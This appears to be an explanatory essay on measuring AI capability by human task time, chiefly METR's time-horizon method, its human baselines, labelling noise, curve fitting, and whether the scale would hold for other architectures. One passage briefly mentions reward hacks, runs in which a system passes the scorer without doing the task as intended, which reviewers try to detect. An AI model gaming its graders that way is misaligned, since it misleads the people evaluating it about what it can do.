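# Measuring AI by human task time and human baselines: would the scale hold for a different kind of AI?

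## Why AI is measured against people, and what independence from architecture would require

Some measures of AI ability are based on human performance. One kind compares a system's score with the score that people reach on the same task. The other uses the time a task takes a qualified person to estimate the task length at which the system begins to fail. Both require only the system's results and no knowledge of its inner workings, so they seem applicable to any kind of AI. But nearly all the systems that researchers have measured by human task time are large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then trained further to carry out tasks. No experiment has settled whether a given number would mean the same thing for a system of very different design.

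### The search for a common unit

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the share solved. Systems score low at first, but as developers improve them, the best scores become too close for the benchmark to separate the systems. Researchers call this saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured it on 60 text benchmarks with an index that rises as the gaps between the five best models shrink towards the size of the noise. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60. Even among benchmarks released in the previous two years, about 43% had already saturated. Scores can also bunch at a low level, when a whole generation of models fails the same items. Akhtar and colleagues point out that such a benchmark may start to separate systems again after a shift in how models work, such as the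 arrival of models that reason at length or use tools.

Scores on different benchmarks can't be compared either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test on which OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Similarly, two strong recent models would both get close to full marks on an easy common-sense test. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a researcher at the Berkeley nonprofit METR, says that the older practice was to compare the simple problems of 2017 with the hard ones of 2025 and judge by feel how far apart they were.

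The way benchmark makers choose questions causes another problem. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that some well-known benchmarks kept only the problems that the best language models at the time got wrong. This biases any comparison with people and makes the test specific to language models, since a different kind of system may find the same questions easy.

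One remedy uses no human measurement. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark to 1,324 scores. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ranking is sensible, but the unit has no meaning of its own, and Ho and colleagues concede that a capability of about 2.6 is hard to interpret by itself. To give the numbers meaning, they compared them with METR's human-time figures and found that they accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those figures.

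Human performance is a unit of measurement that readers already understand. In a video game, for example, random button-pressing might earn 100 points and a practised player 1,100. The player's score is the human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. A system that earns 850 has covered three quarters of the distance from random play to the baseline, so its human-normalised score is 75%. Researchers have long reported Atari results this way.

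To measure AI by human task time, Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, paid professionals to attempt software tasks and timed them. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A system's time horizon is the human task time at which it has a stated chance of success, usually 50%, according to a curve fitted to its successes and failures. In these measurements, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The horizon is not the time the AI itself takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier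 AI Models*.

A scale in human time still has a ceiling, because it extends only as far as the tasks that someone has built and timed. To place a system on it, testers need some tasks that the system can do and some that it cannot. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 hours to 66, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called even an enlarged suite nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to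 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Architecture, capability profile and task distribution

An AI system's architecture is its basic design and the way it learns. Chatbots from rival companies mostly share the same architecture, but a language model's differs from that of a program that learns a game by trial and error from the pixels on the screen.

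A capability profile is the pattern of a system's strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. Current models have uneven profiles by human standards. In the November update, some of their abilities continued to grow exponentially, yet when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Profiles also differ between language models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than predicted from their single capability number on a test of repairing real software and lower than predicted on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. These are modest differences between similar models. A system that learned in another way could have a profile that differs much more from all of theirs.

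The task distribution is the population of tasks that a test suite is meant to represent, including how much weight each kind of task gets. It can considerably affect a model's estimated time horizon. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, revising some old tasks and dropping others, and re-estimated the horizons of older models (METR, 2026). The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. METR attributes most of this to the new task mix and random noise, and a small part to a change of testing software. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new suite didn't change which of those two models ranked higher, but with two systems of opposite strengths, the choice of tasks could.

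### Item response theory

Several of these scales are based on item response theory, a set of statistical models long used for school tests. The models estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together, from who passed which items. Suppose two AI systems try to rename a file, fix a bug and build a web server. System A does the first two, and system B only renames the file. From these results alone, one would infer that A is more capable than B and that the tasks are listed from easiest to hardest. Item response theory applies the same reasoning to many test takers and items at once, but with probabilities of passing instead of certain passes and failures.

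If B instead renames the file, fails on the bug and builds the server, each system has passed two tasks. The server is now harder than the bug for A but easier for B, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The simplest version of the theory would still give both systems the same number and treat the misfit as chance. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, from September 2026, presents a method for auditing benchmarks question by question to find which capabilities they measure, the kind of information that is lost in a single number.

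In the standard theory, a task's difficulty is estimated from the test takers' results. If the test takers are all language models, the estimate reflects difficulty for language models, and results from another architecture might reorder the tasks. METR's method keeps much of the statistics but, as Kwa and colleagues explain, takes difficulty from human time instead of the systems' results. If an engineer needs four hours to build the server, it counts as a four-hour task whichever machine attempts it later. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this capability anchoring. The fixed anchor is attractive for measuring unfamiliar systems, but the method could go wrong because a task's difficulty for people may differ from its difficulty for the system.

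### Four assumptions

Someone preparing for AI of unknown design has good reason to want a measure based only on results. Parameter counts and training compute describe how developers build today's models, and researchers would have to work out again how those figures relate to ability in a new design. This matters in practice because, as Kwa and colleagues note, many developers of the most advanced systems have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards a system needs. A threshold defined by what a system can do might still apply when the design changes.

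Rein warned on AXRP that new paradigms in AI might change the trends METR observes. His warning is about the speed of progress, which can change while the scale remains valid. A new paradigm that also changed what the scale measures would be a worse problem. A sudden jump in the readings could then be a jump in ability or an artefact of the measure, and the plot alone would not show which.

To call a scale of this kind independent of architecture is to assume four things:

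1. Testers can give the test to the new system.
2. Tasks that take people longer are also harder for that system.
3. One number summarises the system well enough to rank it against others.
4. The same number supports the same prediction about real work, whatever kind of system earned it.

Scores relative to people need no timing, so they don't need the assumption about longer tasks, but they still need the other three. Any of the four can fail while the rest hold. A system might have no trouble taking the tests but find eight-hour tasks no harder than ten-minute ones, and then its time horizon would have no clear value. Another might have exactly the same order of difficulty as people on tidy software tasks but be little use in an office where nobody writes down the instructions.

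Nguyen and Fithian have their own checklist for whether time horizons measure what people take them to measure. They assume that the tasks represent real ones, that one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough, and that human time has an objective and consistent meaning. They test whether human time predicts success and whether equal jumps mean the same thing at different points on the scale. The checklist doesn't include whether a system can be given the test at all, and they had no reason to raise this, since all 26 systems in their data were language models.

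The four assumptions can be tested separately, but almost all the evidence comes from language models, which resemble one another. Kwa and colleagues compared which tasks each model completes and found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models, so testing 26 of them provides far fewer than 26 independent checks. Models from GPT-4 onwards are more alike in this respect than earlier ones, though Rein did not know whether this reflects the models or METR's way of running them. Outside language models, game-playing programs have scores relative to people but usually no time horizons. Robots may need a different scale. Nguyen and Fithian suspect that human time may not be the best label for the difficulty of physical tasks. People are also very different from language models, so any match between human time and difficulty for these models already shows the scale holding across two kinds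 of system, though training on human writing may have made them more alike.

### Giving the test to a new kind of system

For each task in METR's suite, people and AI systems get the same instructions, answer field and scorer, usually a program that judges success or failure. The AI also needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model its tools, shows it the result of each action and lets it act again. A system that cannot take in the instructions, use the tools or return an answer in a form the scorer can read will get a zero, which is not evidence about its ability.

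This has already happened within one family of models. GPT-2, an ancestor of today's agents, fails completely when testers put it in the modern agent loop, as Rein told AXRP. For a multiple-choice question that takes a person three seconds, testers can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, but longer tasks have no options to compare. When METR moved to its larger suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed significant changes to the scaffold, and kept their old estimates to extend the trend back to 2019. If seven years of development in one family can disrupt measurement like this, a change of architecture could easily do the same.

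Even for models that can take the test, results depend on how well the scaffold suits the system. On identical tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes under METR's old testing software and 6.0 under the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The margins of error are wide enough to cover both changes, but a task-by-task comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old software. Before the scored runs, METR chooses a scaffold using a small practice set and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. Testers have years of experience doing this for language models but would have none with a new design, so their first measurements of it would probably be too low.

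Engineers could often build an adapter for the new system. If the adapter is a language model that reads the instructions and passes commands to the new system, the score measures the two together. METR also limits the effort allowed in each run, according to Rein to something like 8 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A system that does not work in tokens would need a different limit, and the choice of limit could change its score.

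As well as using the scorer's output, METR's reviewers check for reward hacks, runs in which a system satisfies the scorer without doing the task as intended. They find suspect runs using language models, keyword searches and their own reading. All these methods depend on a readable record of what the system did. An architecture that left no such record could still take the test, but testers would have less reason to trust its passes.

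## Human time: whose time is measured, and how

Even when a new kind of system can take the test, its horizon is stated in hours of human work. When METR labels a task as one hour long, the label depends on who attempted it, what they knew beforehand and which attempts METR counted. Any error in the label affects the measured horizon of every system that attempts the task.

### From attempts to a human time

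METR pays people to do tasks and asks them to finish as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful completion times. The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product. It suits quantities that vary by ratios, because a person who takes twice as long as usual and one who takes half as long cancel out. In an ordinary average, the slow person would count for more.

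Suppose four engineers try to write a script that converts data from one format to another. Three succeed, after 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and the fourth gives up after 240. The human time is calculated from only the successful attempts, as the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes. If the fourth engineer had succeeded at 240 minutes, the human time would have been 85 minutes, or 41% more. Even that is probably too low, because the fourth engineer still hadn't finished by then.

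Including the failed attempt's time in the calculation doesn't work in general. Had the fourth engineer quit after 20 minutes, the figure would have dropped to 46 minutes, even though a failure doesn't show that a task is quick. A better method would treat the 20 minutes as a lower limit on the time that engineer needed, but it requires modeling how much longer the work would have taken. An employer might prefer to measure paid time per finished script. With the 240-minute failure, the four engineers worked 450 minutes for three finished scripts, or 150 minutes per script.

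Counting only successful attempts is defensible, because a failed attempt has no completion time and people fail for reasons that have little to do with a task's length, such as missing a piece of knowledge or losing patience. But when many people fail a task, those who succeed are likely to be the most able or the best prepared. Their times are shorter than the whole group would have needed, and this bias is probably largest on the hardest tasks.

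### The people and their attempts

METR's baseliners, the people it pays to attempt the tasks, are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to Kwa and colleagues. A less experienced group would probably have taken longer, which would have made every AI system's measured horizon longer.

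The tasks come from three suites. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contains varied software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench contains a few difficult problems in machine learning research, and SWAA (software atomic actions) contains single steps that take a software developer from one to 30 seconds. The table shows the human data that Kwa and colleagues used in the original study.

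| Suite | Tasks | Human attempts | Successful attempts | Source of the human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 249 | 236 | Successful attempts |
| HCAST | 97 | 558, including RE-Bench | 286, including RE-Bench | Successful attempts, or an estimate for 21 tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | Counted with HCAST | Counted with HCAST | Fixed at eight hours |

The attempts took 2,529 hours in total. SWAA tasks take seconds, so nearly all of those hours went into the 558 longer attempts, which averaged about four and a half hours each. Of the longer attempts, 51% succeeded, compared with 95% on SWAA, so the longer tasks with human data have an average of about three and a half successes each.

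On an HCAST task, the baseliner works towards a target score, and the time taken to reach it is used to calculate the task's human time. An AI system has to reach the same score to pass. RE-Bench instead fixes the time and lets the score vary. Kwa and colleagues rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of human runs that lasted between seven and nine hours. Eight hours is therefore the time people were given, not the time they needed to finish. Because the pass mark is an average, probably about half of those runs fell short of it. The time horizon calculation nevertheless treats an eight-hour RE-Bench task and an eight-hour HCAST task as equally long.

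This comparison between people and machines has the strengths that both face the same pass mark and that METR reports who the people were and how often they failed. Its weaknesses are that there are few successes per task and that it is difficult to know how hard people tried, since they were working for pay. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises a concern about the financial incentive for contractors and subcontractors to exaggerate or lie. If they overstated their hours, both human times and AI horizons would be too long.

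### Tasks that nobody has timed

Some tasks have no successful human attempt, because nobody tried them or everyone who tried failed. A researcher estimates the time for these tasks, sometimes after asking an expert. The original study used such estimates for about one task in eight.

Estimated human times are much more common among long tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 have estimates. METR also revised 53 of its older tasks and gave about half of them a new human time.

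Measuring human time on long tasks is expensive. If half of all attempts at a 20-hour task fail, a tester would need about six experts and perhaps 120 hours of skilled work to get three successes, and the suite would gain a reliable time label for only one task.

METR (2026) has estimated how noisy the labels are. It models each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and uses tasks that several people completed to estimate how much that factor varies. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of the true length. Under the same model, the geometric mean of three successful attempts would fall within a factor of about 1.8 equally often. The researchers' estimates are less accurate than a single attempt, with 80% of them within a factor of four. For a task labelled as 16 hours, that range is four to 64 hours.

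The estimates may be even less accurate than METR's check suggests, because the check used tasks for which a researcher had made an estimate and a baseliner had later succeeded. This method can't check estimates for tasks where every human attempt has failed, and those tasks are presumably among the hardest to judge.

Noise in the time estimates also tends to inflate the top of the scale. If many tasks take between six and ten hours and the estimates scatter widely, most tasks labelled as 25 hours will be ones whose times were overestimated. METR concludes that the labels on most of its longest tasks are probably too high, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. Capping every label at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. METR also added extra noise to the labels, measured its effect and extrapolated back to labels with no noise. This reduced the horizon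 of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

For earlier models, these errors made little difference. The HCAST contributor repeated METR's analysis using only the tasks with measured times and found almost the same trend. One explanation in the *Notes* is that AI systems never succeeded at most of the estimated tasks. If a model always fails a task, it matters little whether the label is 12 hours or 24. But stronger models now solve some of the longest tasks, so their horizons depend on how those tasks are labelled. METR's noise correction substantially changes 50% horizons only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

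### A newcomer's hour and an employee's hour

Baseliners know their field but not the particular project. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the code. It says its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take to do equivalent work in an ordinary job.

People who know a codebase can be much faster at working on it than outsiders. Kwa and colleagues took a small set of changes that METR's staff had made to their own software and had outside contractors attempt the same work. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If those ratios held elsewhere, a model with a two-hour horizon based on contractors' times would have a horizon of 7 to 24 minutes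 based on maintainers' times.

Either kind of hour would work as a unit if every task used it, but comparisons become unreliable when the amount of context varies between tasks. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to well-known open-source programs. Its time labels are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. The labels were too short compared with the time METR's contractors needed, especially for the easiest repairs. This understates the ability of weak models, which manage only the easy repairs, more than that of strong models, so progress looks faster. On SWE-bench Verified the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, and Kwa and colleagues name the labels as a possible cause.

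Newcomers are a fair standard for a language model that also starts each task without knowing the project, but they might be a less fair one for a different architecture. Suppose a new system learned continuously from its work, so that after a month on a project it was as quick as the maintainers. On a set of unrelated tasks, it would start each one without that experience and could get the same horizon as a language model that never improved, even though a company using both on a long project would soon find the new system more useful.

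### Why a thousand short problems are not one long task

METR wants each task to be a coherent piece of work that people can't trivially split into independent parts. By this rule, 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because enough people could finish them all in an hour. Searching ten million words for a few scattered facts isn't a long task either, since many readers could each search a portion. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

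Without this rule, a system could score higher on the scale just by doing more tasks. A spreadsheet can do a million sums that would each take a person a minute, or roughly eight years of full-time work in total, but nobody would say it can carry out an eight-year project. The rule therefore matters for comparing designs, because an architecture that did thousands of simple jobs at once would not get a longer horizon for doing so. Its horizon would depend on how well it handled work in which later steps build on earlier ones.

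The rule still depends on how people divide up work. Many real projects are partly separable. A system that could take in an entire body of code at once might find independent parts where a person has to go through the code in order, but the task would still be labeled with the person's hours.

### People fail the long tasks too

A task's human time is the time taken by the people who completed it, so an expert hired for eight hours might not finish an eight-hour task. Baseliners succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, and they would have a limited time horizon if testers scored them as they score AI systems. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at about half of eight-hour tasks, and a typical baseliner might do no better.

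*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a measure that takes human failures into account. It fits one curve to the success rates of METR's baseliners and another to those of an AI model. The horizon is the task length at which the curves cross, and up to that length the model is more reliable than the people. On this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Part of the difference may arise because, when two curves fall at similar rates, a small improvement in one can move their crossing point a long way.

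This measure shows whether the machine is more dependable than a person at the same task, which many readers probably want to know. It also relies much more heavily on human failures. A contractor who gives up on an unfamiliar problem after an afternoon might have solved it in a normal job by asking a colleague or returning to it the next day. If so, the human curve is too low and the crossing point is too far along. METR has generally given little emphasis to its baseliners' success rates, which is understandable given how few attempts there are at each task.

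### How much errors in human time matter

METR's standard analysis treats every human time as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, Ofir Reich, posting as ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked it to allow for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and estimated times. This widened the confidence intervals for models' horizons by a modest 14%, but they were already very wide.

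An error that affects all tasks in the same direction matters more, and could easily arise if the contractors as a group were unusually slow or good. Reich found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's estimate of the spread between attempts corresponds to a factor of about 2.2, so the two analyses agree fairly well on how much people differ.

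When Reich accounted for failed human attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. As in the example of the four engineers, the tasks are longer than their labels, so a model that completes them gets a longer horizon. METR's correction for noise would lower the horizons of the most recent models, perhaps by a quarter or more. No published analysis yet settles how far the two corrections offset each other, and a horizon of 12 hours is best read as anything from several hours to a few working days.

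The trend is much more secure. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Multiplying every human time by the same number rescales all the horizons equally, so the ratios between systems stay the same. In METR's January figures, GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes and o3 has one of 121. If every human time were too short by a factor of 2.3, the corrected horizons would be about 492 and 278 minutes, and GPT-5's would still be 1.8 times as long as o3's.

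Reich could not test one possible bias that would alter the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the labelled times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. A task labelled as eight hours might take an average baseliner 16, while a task labelled as ten minutes would take ten. Progress would then be faster than it appears. Reich has asked METR for the data needed to check.

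### When the errors stop cancelling

Language models tend to succeed at the same tasks, so the errors in their horizons are strongly correlated. A task that is unusually easy for its length raises the estimates for all of them. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. A wrong label affects the horizons of two models similarly if they pass and fail the same tasks.

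A system with a very different capability profile would not get this protection. In a hypothetical suite, the debugging tasks have accurate time labels, but the labels on tasks that involve speeding up programs are twice as long as they should be. One system is good at debugging and can handle tasks that take people four hours. Another is good at speeding up programs and can also handle four-hour tasks, but those tasks are labeled as eight hours. The second system appears twice as capable only because the labeling errors affect the kind of work it does well.

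Something similar can happen even among language models. METR recalculated models' 50% horizons without the public tasks in its current suite, which include all five RE-Bench tasks. Most horizons changed by no more than about 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. METR attributes the fall to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, which appear to be genuine. The RE-Bench tasks are optimisation problems, where the aim is to get the highest possible score, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at them. Much of its lead therefore came from five tasks that share a fixed label of eight hours. If a new architecture were even better at such problems, or weak at them, its measured horizon would depend even more on whether eight hours was the right label.

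## How a time horizon is calculated

Once every task has a human time and a pass mark, METR calculates a time horizon from each system's results separately. Adding a new kind of AI would therefore not change any existing horizon, and the language models' results would not affect the new system's horizon. But the method assumes that success falls with task length along a curve of a particular shape, and the strongest models' horizons depend heavily on that shape.

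### Fitting the curve

METR runs each system several times on each task, because the same system can pass on one run and fail on the next. METR made about eight runs per task in the original study and later used six. A system that passes six of eight runs has a 75% success rate on that task.

The next step is to predict the success rate from the task's human time. A straight line would soon go above 100% or below zero, so the method works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, and a rate of 50% means odds of 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 1.39 at 80%, zero at 50% and −1.39 at 20%. Log-odds can take any value, so a straight line can describe them:

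log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time in minutes)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings from one minute, so it is 0 for a one-minute task, 1 for a two-minute task and about 6.9 for a two-hour task. This makes *a* the system's log-odds on a one-minute task and *b* the drop in log-odds each time the task length doubles. Kwa and colleagues write the same line with the horizon itself as one of the two unknowns and with natural logarithms, which make their slope equal to *b* divided by 0.69.

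A computer then finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The 50% horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b*, the task length at which the log-odds reach zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a system's fitted slope *b* is 0.6 and its 50% horizon is 120 minutes. A one-hour task is one doubling shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 and the predicted success rate is 65%. A four-hour task is one doubling longer, so the predicted rate is 35%.

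| Human time | Log-odds | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.14 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 1.80 | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0.60 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.60 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.20 | 23% |

Dividing 1.39 by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31, the number of times to halve 120 minutes to get the 80% horizon, which is about 24 minutes. The same system therefore has a horizon of two hours or about 24 minutes, depending on how reliable its user needs it to be.

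The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends only on the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. Both horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%.

A 99% horizon would be more useful for work in which mistakes have serious consequences. In the example, it would be 36 seconds. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result considerably. Nearly every run should succeed at that level, so the failures recorded by one broken scorer would look like a serious weakness in the system.

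The straight line is an approximation. Kwa and colleagues describe the fit as fairly good, apart from a jump in success rates between the single-step tasks that take under a minute and the longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for language models.

### Task families and confidence intervals

Many tasks in the suite are variations on one another, and a system that can do one can often do the rest. METR groups these into families. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. To limit the influence of large families, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task counts a quarter as much as a task in a family of one, so the whole family counts as four tasks instead of 16. When METR dropped the weights, horizons changed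 by less than 10%.

METR calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with different data by resampling the data already collected. It draws task families at random until it has as many as the suite contains, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs on each task, then fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the interval. In the January figures, GPT-5's interval is 117 to 480 minutes.

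This kind of interval indicates how much the horizon might change if METR drew a new set of tasks from the same population. It leaves out errors in the human times, which ErnestScribbler included in the reanalysis. It also can't account for kinds of work missing from the suite, because it is calculated by resampling the suite's own software tasks. A new architecture could have a narrow interval on METR's suite and a very different horizon on another kind of work.

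### Two common misreadings

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, though people often take it to mean that an AI system can work by itself for two hours. An agent usually finishes much sooner, partly because it can often write a program in one go where an engineer would write a little, test it and look something up. METR doesn't publish the agents' working times because they vary with the setup and the company that hosts the model. A slow system of a different design would get the same horizon as a fast one if it passed the same tasks within METR's limits on each run.

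A model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of these tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An average success rate of 50% does not determine how often a second attempt at a failed task will succeed. If every attempt at every task has an independent 50% chance of success, second attempts succeed half the time. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, the average is still 50%. But a second attempt after a failure then has only a one in six chance of success, because most failures come from tasks the system can never do.

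Human time alone therefore doesn't determine which two-hour tasks a model can do, because that also depends on the content of the tasks and the model's strengths and weaknesses. Two architectures could both have a two-hour horizon yet fail completely on different thirds of the tasks. A company that replaced one with the other would then find that some jobs it had automated no longer worked.

### The measured horizons, from 2025 to 2026

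The researcher Richard Ngo proposed describing AI capability by human task time before METR published its first measurements in March 2025. METR's study used 170 tasks, and its revised version covers 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. The models' horizons doubled about every seven months (an estimate of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240). If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

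Kwa and colleagues argued that such a forecast could still be roughly right even if the horizons had large errors. If every horizon were ten times too long, the true values would be 3.3 doublings lower. At 207 days per doubling, that would delay any milestone by just under two years. An error that affects models unequally would be more serious, because it would also change the doubling time.

The January 2026 revision, version 1.1, changed models' time horizons by unequal amounts. METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. The table shows the effect on seven models.

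| Model | First version, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change | Interval in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 32 to 106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% | 58 to 170 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 117 to 480 |
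| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as the November GPT-4's in the first version and 59 times as long in version 1.1. An error that multiplies every human time by the same number does not change such ratios, but a change of tasks does. The later of the two GPT-4 models seemed clearly better than the earlier one on the first suite, but they are level on the new one.

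The trend became steeper because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days in both versions, but the newer calculation still uses the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The new figure of 131 days falls within the first version's interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that those intervals describe the variation to expect from an entirely new set of tasks, and these two suites share most of their tasks.

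Within a few months, AI models had become too capable for the new suite to measure well. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that the model passed 14 of them at least some of the time. By March, Cotra had raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours, if it could be measured. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about readings above 16 hours.

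Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, with much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A working week is about 40 hours, far above the old suite's limit. The result applies to work with checkable answers, and the models did worse on tasks that require judgment.

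Faisal gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is tenfold growth in a year. Faisal and Newsroom America say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper's main figure was seven months. Four months is close to version 1.1's figure of 131 days for models since 2023. The new rate is between that figure and version 1.1's 89 days for models since 2024, so it is not clear evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. It does show that horizons have continued to grow exponentially on a harder set of tasks.

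### How much depends on the shape of the curve

In March 2026, METR reviewed the assumptions in its calculation after finding a mistake. The software that fitted the curves had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

A flatter curve lengthens a strong model's horizon and shortens a weak model's. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the fit mainly uses tasks that the model usually passes, and a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter length. The mistake therefore exaggerated the difference between old and new models.

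Failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the curve, because the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure on a task where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts about ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. Language models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a shallower slope reduces the penalty for those failures.

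METR tested the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell substantially only for Opus 4.6. METR thinks this is because the model was closest to the end of the suite.

A new architecture could be affected more than this. For example, a system might handle long engineering projects well but regularly fail one-minute lookups because it was never trained on them. Those failures would flatten its curve and could lengthen its 50% horizon. Fixing the weakness would then make the system look worse. Testers would need to check the success rate at each task length as well as the fitted horizon.

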